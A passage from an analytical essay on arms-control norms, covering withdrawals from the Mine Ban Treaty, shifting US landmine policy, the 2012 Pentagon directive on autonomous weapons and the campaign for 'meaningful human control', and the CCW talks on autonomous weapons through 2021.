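The recent withdrawals are better evidence that the treaty did constrain some governments. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again after leaving, according to FCNL (2021, since updated). They did not make them while they were members. A government would have little reason to leave a treaty that only forbade what it didn't want to do anyway.

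Non-members also changed their conduct. In late 2025 the Monitor counted 31 countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty and listed only twelve as producers or possible producers, four of them apparently active. The United States was not among the twelve. Apart from one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, it had not used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and it exported none between its 1992 moratorium and 2024.

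Adam Bower's account of American policy, in which presidents gradually accepted the campaigners' arguments, fits this record well. American conduct also changed much less than policy did. Bush's policy permitted self-destructing mines for ten years and Trump's for more than two, but commanders didn't use them.

American forces may not have needed mines. The United States spent most of those years fighting insurgents, against whom scattered mines are little help. Congress's auditors reported in *Information on U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War* (2002) that some commanders had been reluctant to use mines even against Iraq's army, for fear of harming or slowing their own troops. So the United States lost little by not using mines, and one cannot tell how much of its restraint was due to the norm against them.

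The war in Ukraine was a harder test of the US limits on antipersonnel mines. In late 2024 Ukraine was losing ground to infantry attacks, and mines seemed useful again. Biden, who had restored the limits two years earlier, sent Ukraine mines, then sent more twelve days later. His officials called this a limited exception. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, that suggests they believed a norm existed, since people only excuse themselves when they believe there is one. But the norm did not stop the US from sending mines to a member of the treaty that forbids them.

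Israel's decision to resume making cluster munitions is a similar case. States outside the treaty did change their behaviour, but they could change it back as soon as someone offered a contract.

### Leaving a treaty

Lithuania became the first country to leave any humanitarian disarmament treaty when its withdrawal from the cluster munitions convention took effect on 6 March 2025. That month, ministers from Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Finland's prime minister recommended in April that Finland leave too, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). The five parliaments voted to withdraw, and the governments gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August 2025. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice, with Poland's the last, in February 2026.

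All five said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had changed their situation. Their argument is serious, because Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively, and mines are most useful to an army defending a long border against a larger army. Critics at the members' annual meeting answered that mines cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and that their military value does not justify the harm. Of the six NATO countries with a land border with Russia, only Norway stayed in the treaty.

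Leaving the treaty was more public than replacing a memo. The five governments argued their case in parliament, while Hegseth's interim rules took effect on the day he signed them, and the public learned of them from a newspaper seventeen days later. Withdrawal also required at least six months' notice, which gave allies and campaigners time to object.

Leaving the Mine Ban Treaty was not much slower in practice than replacing an American landmine policy. The Baltic states left nine months after their ministers recommended it, and Poland left after eleven. No American president has replaced a landmine policy sooner than ten months after taking office. However, the treaty's notice period is the only one of these delays that a government cannot shorten, so a president could sign a new memo on the first day.

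Governments that withdrew seem to have faced few political consequences. Forty-seven countries condemned Lithuania for leaving the cluster munitions treaty, but less than four months after that exit took effect, it gave notice that it would leave the Mine Ban Treaty too. In December 2025 the remaining members of the Mine Ban Treaty expressed "regret" at the withdrawals and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too mild. The members of the cluster munitions treaty have been milder still. A Convention on Cluster Munitions paper for their 2026 review conference described the withdrawal as a state exercising its national sovereignty, which is legally correct but will not discourage other governments that want to leave.

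Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that withdraws from the Mine Ban Treaty while at war stays bound until the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, arguing that a state may do so during an international armed conflict, UN News (2025) reports. The other members rejected this and declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They are almost certainly right about the text, which forbids mines in all circumstances and has no clause on suspension, and a weapons treaty would be worth little if its members could suspend it when they went to war.

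Ukraine's refusal to accept the answer is also understandable. It had been invaded by a country that uses the weapon freely, while five neighbours and allies that had not been invaded were free to leave. The rule against wartime exit kept Ukraine legally a member but did not stop its army from using mines, which the Monitor has found it does.

After leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, the five governments remain bound by the CCW's mine protocol, which has rules on marking, detection and self-destruction. Lithuania had no such fallback when it left the cluster munitions treaty, because the CCW has no protocol limiting those weapons. Campaigners and their allies defeated the draft of one in 2011. The draft was so weak that it would have restricted Lithuania little, but defeating it had a drawback that was hard to see at the time, since a weak rule can still bind countries that leave a stronger one.

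### Does the arithmetic of self-regulation explain the reversals?

In the model described at the start, voluntary restraint is worthwhile only while the loss it causes, V, is smaller than (p − q) × L, the expected loss from the binding rule that it averts. No other government can force the United States into either treaty, and Congress has passed no ban on using mines since Leahy let Clinton waive his. So p has been close to zero for most of this period, and we would expect presidents to have kept only the restraints that required them to give up almost nothing.

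That fits the two abandoned deadlines as well as the persistent mines, which no president brought back. Suppose that restraint brings an official 10 points a year in avoided criticism, with no drawbacks for ten years and drawbacks of 15 points a year from the eleventh. The official gains by announcing the policy now and dropping it just before the eleventh year. The Gates memo worked almost exactly this way. The Pentagon could use it against the Dublin treaty from the first day, but would lose most of the old stock only in 2019.

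A less cynical explanation is that Gates expected safer munitions to be ready by then. The outcome is the same either way, because the officials in office when the deadline arrives did not make the promise and have little reason to keep it.

The model is worse at explaining the years when policy tightened. In 2014 and 2022 nobody was threatening the United States with a binding rule, yet Obama and Biden gave up most uses of mines. According to Just Security, Obama's officials announced their policy on the last day of a conference of treaty members in Mozambique and promised to work towards joining the treaty. They apparently wanted the approval of the countries attending. The model could account for this if L included that approval and Democratic presidents valued it more than Republican ones, but a formula with a different L for each president can fit any history. Bower's explanation, that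 officials who accept an argument in public find it hard to act against it, fits 2014 and 2022 better, but it fits 2020 and 2025 badly because the officials who reversed the policy had never accepted the argument.

The growing military disadvantage of going without these weapons explains the treaty withdrawals better than it explains the American reversals. The five governments left when the threat from Russia made mines look valuable to them, and most other members, whose situation had not changed, stayed. The pressures that end a memo can therefore also lead a state to leave a treaty. But leaving a treaty takes longer and involves a public argument, and a treaty removes the most common reason for reversal in Washington, which was that the other party had won an election. Governments changed hands many times in the treaties' member states between 1999 and 2024, and no member left the Mine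 Ban Treaty.

A government gives up least by accepting a binding rule when it has no wish to use the weapon, which is also when the rule seems least urgent. For the United States, the best time to join the Mine Ban Treaty was probably around 2014. It had not used mines on any scale for more than twenty years, and the minefields in Korea, which it had long given as its reason for staying out, were already under South Korean control. Joining would still have taken 67 votes in the Senate, which Obama probably did not have. He issued a policy instead, and Trump cancelled it in January 2020.

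## The 2012 report against killer robots and the Pentagon directive issued two days later

On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which asked governments to ban weapons that did not yet exist. On 21 November, Ashton Carter, the US deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, the first policy any government had announced on such weapons. Opponents of landmines and cluster munitions had asked armies to give up weapons they already owned. If governments accept limits on a weapon most easily before they want it, 2012 was a good time to propose a ban. But the campaigners had no victims to photograph, and no government had offered to host a treaty conference.

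### How the issue reached Human Rights Watch

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who had never campaigned before, began calling for an international code of conduct on armed robots in 2007. In 2009 he and three other academics, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They sought support from the large humanitarian organizations, but Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both declined at first because they considered the subject "too science-fiction", according to *Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019). Diplomats had reacted similarly to blinding lasers in 1986.

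The political scientist Charli Carpenter was then studying why some causes never become campaigns, and autonomous weapons were one of her cases. She found that the organizations that had turned Sharkey down usually decided which causes did. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, she wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross was "the single most important variable" explaining which weapons campaigns become prominent. Scholars call such organizations gatekeepers. Smaller groups tend to follow once one of them commits staff and money to an issue, which otherwise tends to stay with specialists. In Carpenter's account, the Red Cross made autonomous weapons a respectable concern in September 2011, when its president, Jakob Kellenberger, discussed them in a speech. She thought Human Rights Watch's report then had an even greater effect.

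Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give a different account. They point out that Kellenberger's speech was hardly a call to action, since he suggested that such weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties than existing ones. At Human Rights Watch the subject first appeared in a planning memo in October 2011, which colleagues passed around for about a year "with no particular urgency", according to Mary Wareham of its arms division. In March 2012 Article 36, a small British group, became the first NGO to call publicly for a ban. Its founders, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes, had worked together on the cluster munitions campaign and were looking for new issues. Human Rights Watch began its research soon afterwards. Wareham told the two scholars, "We don't do arms control." They conclude that organizations and individual campaigners were competing to lead the next weapons campaign, and asked for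 a ban because that was what they knew how to campaign for.

Their dates do not quite fit together. If the memo circulated without urgency for a full year, it was still circulating that way in the autumn of 2012, when the report must have been nearly finished. They also contrast the campaigners' demand for a ban with the roboticists' preference for regulation, but Carpenter wrote that the roboticists' committee had proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin as early as 2010.

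Carpenter's finding also has a weakness, because large organizations may pick causes that would have succeeded anyway. It has exceptions too, such as the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, which a physicians' group launched in 2007 without the gatekeepers' approval and which won a treaty ten years later. But the case of autonomous weapons mostly supports her. Scientists had been calling for action for five years and Article 36 for eight months, but the coalition formed only when Human Rights Watch was ready to publish. Seven NGOs agreed to create it at a meeting in New York on 17 November 2012, two days before the report appeared.

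### What the report asked for

Steve Goose, who had worked on the laser and landmine bans, edited *Losing Humanity*, and Jody Williams commented extensively on the draft. The report's main argument came from the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians and not to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argued that both rules depend on human judgment. To tell a frightened civilian from a dangerous fighter, for example, a soldier has to understand what the person intends, which they thought no robot could do. They therefore asked for international and national laws against developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

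"Losing Humanity" sorted weapons by what the human operator does. With a human "in the loop", a person chooses the target. With a human "on the loop", the weapon chooses and a person can stop it. With a human "out of the loop", the weapon chooses and attacks without human involvement. The report's proposed ban would cover weapons that leave humans out of the loop, and those whose supervisor has too little time or information to make a difference. It would not cover automatic defences such as the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship.

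Mark Gubrud, an early opponent of autonomous weapons, commented under Carpenter's post that the report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines can't do. He feared the campaign would get stuck in arguments about the limits of AI, and preferred to say that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision, however good the machine is. Carpenter answered that experienced campaigners choose the argument most likely to move a particular audience, and that protecting civilians was the one military and humanitarian lawyers would listen to. She was probably right about 2012, but Gubrud was right about the longer term. An argument based on what machines can't understand gets weaker each time they improve, and they have improved a great deal since.

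### What the directive required

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) classifies a weapon as autonomous if it selects and engages targets without further human intervention, even if a person is watching and can stop it. Semi-autonomous weapons, which include most homing missiles, attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Saxon's *A human touch* (2016), the drafters based the definition on selecting and engaging targets because they wanted to focus on the use of lethal force, where human judgment and the law of war both apply.

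Designers of either type had to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The drafters left "appropriate" undefined. They did specify which weapons the department's most senior officials had to see:

| Weapon | Example | Senior review in 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Homing missile | None, but on an uncrewed aircraft that loses its link, it must not pick new targets |
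| Autonomous and supervised, defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle from sudden or massed attack | Aegis, a US Navy defence system | None, unless it would select people as targets |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment | Electronic attack on a radar | None |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Drone that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself | Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, twice |

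The three officials had to approve a weapon before formal development, when the department starts to spend large sums, and again before troops received it. At the first stage they had to be satisfied that:

- the design left room for appropriate human judgment
- the weapon would finish its attack in the time its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions
- it had safeguards against failure and against enemies taking it over
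- there was a plan to test it under realistic conditions
- lawyers had done a preliminary review.

At the second stage they needed test results, trained operators and a full legal review. In cases of "urgent military operational need" they could ask the deputy secretary, whose office had issued the rules under Carter, to waive everything except the legal review.

The directive did not cover cyber weapons or mines. Once laid, a landmine attacks without further human intervention, so it would otherwise have met the department's definition of an autonomous weapon. Excluding mines kept the twenty-year dispute over them out of the new policy.

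### Was the directive a reply?

On 27 November Gubrud wrote on the roboticists' website that the Pentagon's approach "seems calculated to preempt the main thrust of HRW's report". He reasoned in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Gubrud, 2012) that the department had made commanders and operators responsible for obeying the law. If a person decides where and when to use the weapon, it matters less whether the weapon can make legal judgments, and the report's central argument is much weaker.

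Carpenter quoted this passage in a second post on Duck of Minerva. She wrote that the directive was unlikely to calm fears about the law of war, and that she was "not so sure that is the purpose". The clearest statement she could find in it was the requirement for legal reviews, which would force the department to confront the campaigners' arguments. Otherwise she saw more "ambiguity and flexibility than structure". Gubrud replied in the comments that the ambiguity was useful because it let officials deny that they had approved killer robots without promising never to approve them.

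Both were inferring a motive from the text, and the timing is of limited help. The directive is dated two days after the report, but it is less clear when the public could read it. Gubrud wrote that the department "quietly released" it on 21 November, the day before Thanksgiving. *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), in the journal Industrial Robot, gave the release date as 27 November, although several people had already analysed the text by then.

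The directive could have been a response to the report only if officials had heard about the report in advance, and nobody appears to have said publicly whether they had. They may have, since Human Rights Watch had been working on it for months. But a few weeks' warning would have given them time only to hurry the signature or adjust some wording. The directive's reference list includes a Pentagon instruction dated 26 September 2012, so somebody was still editing the text eight weeks before Carter signed it. That is consistent with a late adjustment, but also with the ordinary process of getting a document through a large department.

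The Pentagon officials who drafted the directive could have been responding to the wider debate without knowing about the report. By the spring of 2012, roboticists, the president of the Red Cross and the campaign group Article 36 had all spoken publicly about autonomous weapons.

Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the policy, describes it in *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) as guidance for people who develop weapons. Developers who wanted to use autonomy in the ways existing weapons already did got a "green light". Anything new got a "yellow light" and went to the senior officials. The criteria were mostly about testing, and the aim, in his paraphrase, was to minimize the chances of "armed robots running amok".

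Drafters have reason to remember their work favorably, but Scharre's account does little to make the Pentagon look humane. He writes plainly that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons and leaves open whether the department would ever approve one. A drafter who had written the policy to placate campaigners would more likely have emphasized its restraint.

The department also had a practical reason to issue the directive in 2012. That summer the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged it to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Programme managers first needed to know which projects required permission. Most of the directive deals with procedural questions like this, such as how to retest software after an update and which office is responsible for training.

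The directive's vocabulary also suggests that it was not a reply to the report, since a reply would probably have followed the report more closely. The Pentagon did not adopt the report's terms, and Carpenter noticed that the categories differed too. Human Rights Watch classified weapons by whether a person selects the target, while the Pentagon gave more weight to whether a person can intervene.

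Pentagon officials openly offered the 2008 memo on cluster munitions as an alternative to a treaty that governments had just adopted. When the Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, there were no treaty talks on those weapons to head off. The economists' model of self-regulation predicts little restraint when the threat of a binding rule is so small. It does not rule out a precaution that requires almost no sacrifice, though, and the directive prohibited nothing the armed forces were then doing.

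So the report almost certainly did not cause the directive, whose drafters seem to have written mainly for their own engineers. The directive later became useful to American diplomats, who could point to its standard in UN discussions when others proposed a stricter one. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, calls the directive's phrase about human judgment a centrepiece of the American position in those discussions.

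### A moratorium or permission to build

Human Rights Watch replied to the directive in detail in April 2013, just before the new coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched publicly. "This policy shows that the United States shares our concern," Goose said in Human Rights Watch's *US: Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). The organization's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, written with the Harvard clinic, described the directive as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. It urged the United States to make the restriction permanent and to lead other governments towards a treaty. Goose had responded similarly to Clinton's conditional promise on landmines in 1998, welcoming it as a commitment and then calling for more.

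The review was also a careful list of complaints:

- Senior officials could approve a lethal autonomous weapon, and the deputy secretary could then waive most of the tests.
- Nobody had explained "appropriate". Would one person overseeing a dozen weapons that choose their own targets be enough?
- The department could sell such weapons abroad.
- The directive did not bind the CIA, which was also carrying out drone strikes.
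- It would expire after ten years at most unless officials renewed it.

Whether the directive was a moratorium depends on how one reads its list of exemptions. Human Rights Watch read the three exempt uses as the limit of what the department allowed, so lethal force by fully autonomous weapons was banned unless the senior review waived the ban. Scharre describes exempt weapons as following the normal route and the others as following a longer one. The wording supports Scharre's reading, since weapons outside the list "must be approved" by the three officials, and the drafters used "waiver" only for the separate power to skip the tests. Goose's press release went further than the Human Rights Watch review and described the policy as requiring a human "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The directive instead required appropriate judgment, and an official could think it appropriate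 for a person to launch a weapon into an area where it would find its own targets.

Others read the same text as permissive. Gubrud wrote that it "basically green-lights" semi-autonomous weapons against any target, including people. He also thought the separate guidelines for reviewing fully autonomous weapons implied that approval would not be unusual.

The law professor Kenneth Anderson liked the directive for the same reason that it worried Gubrud. He and Matthew Waxman had argued against a ban, saying that autonomy arrives in small steps and any line would be arbitrary. In *DOD Directive on "Autonomy in Weapons Systems"*, a post on the blog Opinio Juris, he praised the Pentagon for reviewing weapons at each step and keeping its standard flexible. Human Rights Watch also wanted reviews during development, but it wanted them to show when a ban applied. Anderson thought this mixed "absolute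 apples with incremental oranges". He predicted that other countries automating their weapons would follow the Pentagon's approach.

The directive was most permissive about semi-autonomous weapons, which needed no senior review, so a developer could go a long way towards autonomy without asking anyone senior. Scharre uses the British Brimstone missile to show where the category ends. A pilot who fires several Brimstones at a known group of tanks is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the missiles determine which tank each one hits, because a person has chosen the group. If engineers put the same sensor and software on a drone that patrols an area until tanks appear, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Saxon thought the boundary was already turning into "a distinction without a difference". The Pentagon classed its new long-range anti-ship missile as semi-autonomous, although by his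 account it could fly hundreds of miles after launch and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition and one of the three officials who would have to approve an autonomous weapon, later told Scharre that no weapon had ever triggered the review. He said nothing had been "even remotely close to autonomously lethal". The moratorium that Human Rights Watch had described existed in practice, but only because nobody had asked for permission. When Scharre asked whether a machine should decide in situations that move too fast for people, Kendall said the department hadn't settled that yet.

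### Britain's promise and "meaningful human control"

The campaign's best-known phrase came out of an argument about British policy. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence issued Joint Doctrine Note 2/11, on unmanned aircraft. The note used "autonomous" only for machines with a human level of understanding of their situation. It classed anything less as "automated", even a weapon that found and attacked targets by itself.

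They also imagined a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports to a supervisor. They wrote that letting it fire on its own would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system could properly apply the law's principles and the rules of engagement. They expected this to be difficult and expensive, but thought the necessary artificial intelligence would probably exist in "less than 15 years", which meant by 2026.

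British ministers sounded stricter in March 2013, when Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control" and that no planned offensive system would be able to attack without involving a person. But the same month Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, told an MP that existing law was sufficient and that the government had no plans to call for a ban.

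Article 36 compared these texts in *Killer Robots* (Article 36, 2013), published on 23 April, the day the group hosted the campaign's launch in London. In a press release, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), it asked the government to make its position firm. It welcomed Astor's promise but pointed out that the doctrine note cast doubt on it, and that nobody had said what "human control" involved. Humans set some of the limits of any weapon's mission, so even a fully autonomous weapon would be under human control in the weakest sense.

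The group therefore proposed a legal requirement of "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with at least three parts:

- **Information.** The operator and planners know enough about the target area, the reason for suggesting each target, the purpose of the mission and the weapon's likely effects.
- **Action.** A person has to do something positive to start the attack.
- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the result.

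One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful once a weapon made multiple attacks that each required a new human judgement about the target and the surroundings. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that the word "meaningful" was meant to exclude a person who merely presses a button when a computer prompts them.

The campaigners thus developed their standard by amending a minister's sentence. This was shrewd, because the government had already conceded "human control" and could hardly argue that the control need not be meaningful. The standard was also stricter than the American phrase. A commander can exercise judgment hours before an attack, when deciding where to send a weapon, but control over individual attacks requires a person to be involved in each one.

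UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that the phrase "meaningful human control" was spreading without its most precise part, "over individual attacks". People could then use it to mean control over a weapon in general, or over some of its functions. This looser form was easier for diplomats to support and much closer to the American standard.

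In a Commons debate on 17 June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the British minister Burt restated Astor's promises and said that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons. He said some defensive systems could operate automatically, but "there is always a person involved in setting the parameters". Article 36 had called this minimal kind of control insufficient two months earlier. The promise also constrained Britain little under the doctrine note's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, because nobody knew how to build a weapon that met it.

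Article 36 had challenged this position. If ministers thought fully autonomous weapons were illegal, it argued, they could support a treaty banning them explicitly. If they thought the weapons were legal, only the government's own promise ruled them out, which was a reason to want a treaty. This argument should have persuaded anyone who wanted the promise to last. Ministers kept saying that existing law was enough, so they were probably content to keep the option of having such weapons.

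### Restraint before the weapons were useful

Neither government gave up anything its forces wanted in 2012 or 2013. Human Rights Watch warned in its review that American self-restraint "may not be sustainable" if other countries deployed the weapons and the United States felt it had to follow. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, came close to agreeing in a 2016 interview with Scharre. He said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to a machine, then immediately made an exception for things that move faster than people can react, such as cyber warfare. He added that if opponents fighting at machine speed gained an advantage, "we might have to rethink our theory of the case".

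Larry Schuette, the research director of the Office of Naval Research, told Scharre he expected Americans to oppose autonomous hunter-killer weapons "until we decide we can't live without them". He compared them to unrestricted submarine warfare, the sinking of merchant ships without warning. American naval officers rejected it in the 1920s and 1930s, but the Navy ordered it against Japan four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

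His example is awkward for campaigners as well as for Pentagon officials, because the restraint that collapsed in 1941 was a binding rule. The United States had joined a naval treaty in 1930 that barred submarines from sinking merchant ships before their crews were safe. A treaty on autonomous weapons might not survive such a day either. It would have a better chance when a government merely finds a limit inconvenient.

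The directive lasted longer than Human Rights Watch had feared. The department reissued it in January 2023 without changing the words about human judgment. Those words remained Pentagon policy under presidents of both parties until January 2026, when a memo on military AI "apparently removed" the requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The requirement had lasted about thirteen years, longer than any American landmine policy since 1998. Like the ban on persistent landmines, the directive probably survived several elections because it required little of the armed forces. The officials who wrote it had no treaty to avoid, so it was not pre-emptive self-regulation when Carter signed it, and for most of the time it was in force it did not have to constrain anyone.

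## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2021

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013, and on 15 November the CCW's 117 members agreed to hold talks on autonomous weapons. Over the following years they adopted eleven non-binding guiding principles and argued over whether people should keep "control" of such weapons or exercise "judgment" over their use. In December 2021 they agreed to continue the talks.

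### A mandate to discuss

Campaigners secured the talks with help from a UN official and a French ambassador. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons, and NGOs then pressed the CCW's members to meet, according to the Arms Control Association. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013) reported that 44 states had spoken publicly on the subject by November, all expressing interest and concern. Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel of France, who chaired that year's CCW meeting, proposed three days of informal talks. Members extended them to four, according to Reaching Critical Will (2013), a disarmament group that follows the meetings.

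The campaign against blinding lasers had needed most of a decade to reach this stage, but the 2013 mandate committed members only to discussing "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", as Just Security reported. The chair would write up the results on his own responsibility. Russia, China, Israel and the United States could all agree to these terms. The word "emerging" also directed the talks towards future weapons, which suited governments that already owned defences able to fire by themselves.

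After informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The group first met in 2017. Human Rights Watch's *The Growing International Movement Against Killer Robots* described the CCW's usual approach as "go slow and aim low".

The campaign grew much faster than its support among governments. It had 45 member groups in 2013 and 160 in 2020. Fourteen states backed a ban by October 2016 and about thirty by 2020, mostly poorer countries with no such weapons. Austria was the only European Union member among them. In April 2018, China seemed to support a ban on using the weapons but not on developing them.

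### "Control" or "judgment"

The British group Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" caught on quickly. Frank Sauer, a political scientist who belongs to the roboticists' committee that helped found the campaign, wrote in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) that diplomats and campaigners repeated their commitment to the phrase almost like a mantra. In April 2018 Human Rights Watch (2018) told the expert group that virtually all states wanted to keep human control over the use of force. Most used the words "human control", a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment" to "control", and some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate".

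Human Rights Watch took this as a basis for negotiations, but there was a lot of disagreement behind the choice of adjective. The campaign tried to make the phrase more precise by combining it with "critical functions", the Red Cross's term for a weapon's selecting and attacking of targets. A briefing from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) asked states to define autonomous weapons as those that perform these functions without meaningful human control.

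American diplomats rejected the idea that August in the United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), which defended the standard in the Pentagon's 2012 directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". They made three points:

- **An operator can have control without using judgment.** Someone may control every part of a weapon and still approve each strike by reflex when the computer recommends it.
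- **Taking control away from people can serve their intentions.** An Air Force system takes over a plane that is about to hit the ground, then hands it back to the pilot.
- **The right amount of human involvement varies.** The Phalanx gun stops missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, and better engineering will probably make such cases more common.

The objection that an operator might approve strikes by reflex is weak, because Article 36 had added "meaningful" to exclude such operators. The real disagreement was over the third point, since Article 36 wanted a person to assess each attack. The American diplomats wrote openly that the directive reflected a "deliberate decision" to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions", which largely confirms what critics had suspected in 2012.

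Other governments, including Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Britain, sought a compromise with words such as "supervision", "involvement" and "authority", according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The United States insisted on removing "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from the group's 2019 report, although earlier reports had used it. Brazil and Costa Rica objected. The session ended at 03:08, according to Acheson (2019) in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control*. The report referred instead to "human–machine interaction", a much weaker term because simply turning on a machine counts as interacting with it.

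### The eleven guiding principles

The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten "possible" principles that the experts agreed on that year. In 2019 they added another, now lettered (c), and the CCW's members adopted all eleven that November. The third column below, which is partly inference, compares each principle with the positions that governments and campaigners had taken. It draws on Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), by Richard Moyes.

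| | Content | Whose position it resembles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | The laws of war apply to all weapons | Everyone's, though opponents of new rules relied on it most |
| b | Humans stay responsible, because accountability cannot pass to machines | The campaigners', without their call for a ban |
| c | Human–machine interaction should ensure lawful use, and its extent depends on the weapon and the setting | The campaigners' and the Red Cross's, in words the United States would accept |
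| d | States ensure accountability through a chain of command | The military powers', in answer to the campaigners' warning that nobody would be accountable |
| e | States check whether new weapons are legal | An existing treaty obligation |
| f | States consider hacking, terrorism and proliferation | A general security concern |
| g | Designers and testers assess and reduce risks | Close to the Pentagon directive |
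| h | States consider how the technology could help them comply with the law | The United States' |
| i | Policymakers should not treat machines as people | A general caution, which Moyes thought some NGOs also needed |
| j | Policy should not hamper peaceful technology | Governments worried about regulation |
| k | The CCW is an appropriate framework | Governments that wanted to keep the talks there |

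Principle (c) was the campaigners' main gain. In 2016 the ICRC had asked states to determine the "kind and degree of human control" that law and ethics require. The new principle sets out what states should consider in determining the "quality and extent of human-machine interaction". The task is nearly the same, but the wording omits "control". The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition. Moyes called the principle a useful placeholder but pointed out that "operational context" could mean one particular attack or something as broad as use at sea.

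Principle (h) came mainly from the United States, which had argued the previous year in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) that autonomy could help to protect civilians. The United States (2019) repeated the argument with examples, such as munitions that automatically report where unexploded ones lie. Moyes accepted that better technology might reduce the risk to civilians, but objected that commanders don't need new weapons to comply with the law, because they can already comply by not attacking. He is correct about the law, but his objection doesn't really answer the American argument, because many lawful attacks kill civilians, and more accurate weapons could reduce those deaths.

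The eleven principles prohibit nothing. Members affirmed them "without prejudice" to future discussions, as guidance for the group's work. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer 2021) notes that Germany's foreign ministry described them as a "politically binding regulation". France and Germany also reissued them as a declaration by the Alliance for Multilateralism, an informal group of governments. Moyes observed that the two governments could now say they had delivered the political declaration they had promised. German coalition agreements had called for a ban since 2013.

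### Did the campaign copy the wrong model?

In 2020 Sauer and another political scientist, Elvira Rosert, compared the campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. They divided a campaign's strategy into three parts: how it presents the issue, including which existing taboo it invokes; which organizations, governments and publics it tries to win over; and which forum and voting rules it chooses.

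| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, in 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible harm | Blindness, which people can easily imagine | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital figures | No characteristic injury and no pictures |
| Legal argument | Unnecessary suffering | Cannot tell civilians from soldiers | The same as for landmines, but better technology might answer it |
| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
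| Forum | CCW | Ottawa Process, after the CCW failed | CCW |

Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign was good at winning over organizations and educating diplomats, but that the rest of its strategy did not suit autonomous weapons. Autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and it can vary from one task to the next. An inspector who can recognize a landmine cannot tell from the outside whether a drone needs a person's permission to fire. Rosert and Sauer also thought the name "killer robots" attracted attention but made the subject sound like science fiction, which helped opponents argue that the talks were premature.

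Governments also used definitions to avoid the issue. India suggested that a weapon should count as autonomous only if it could learn by itself or redefine its own mission, and Russia wanted to discuss only future systems with advanced AI. Under definitions like these, a government could have accepted a ban without giving up anything it owned. In a late-night session in August 2019, the Russian delegation repeatedly insisted that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons.

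Rosert and Sauer recommended three changes to the campaign.

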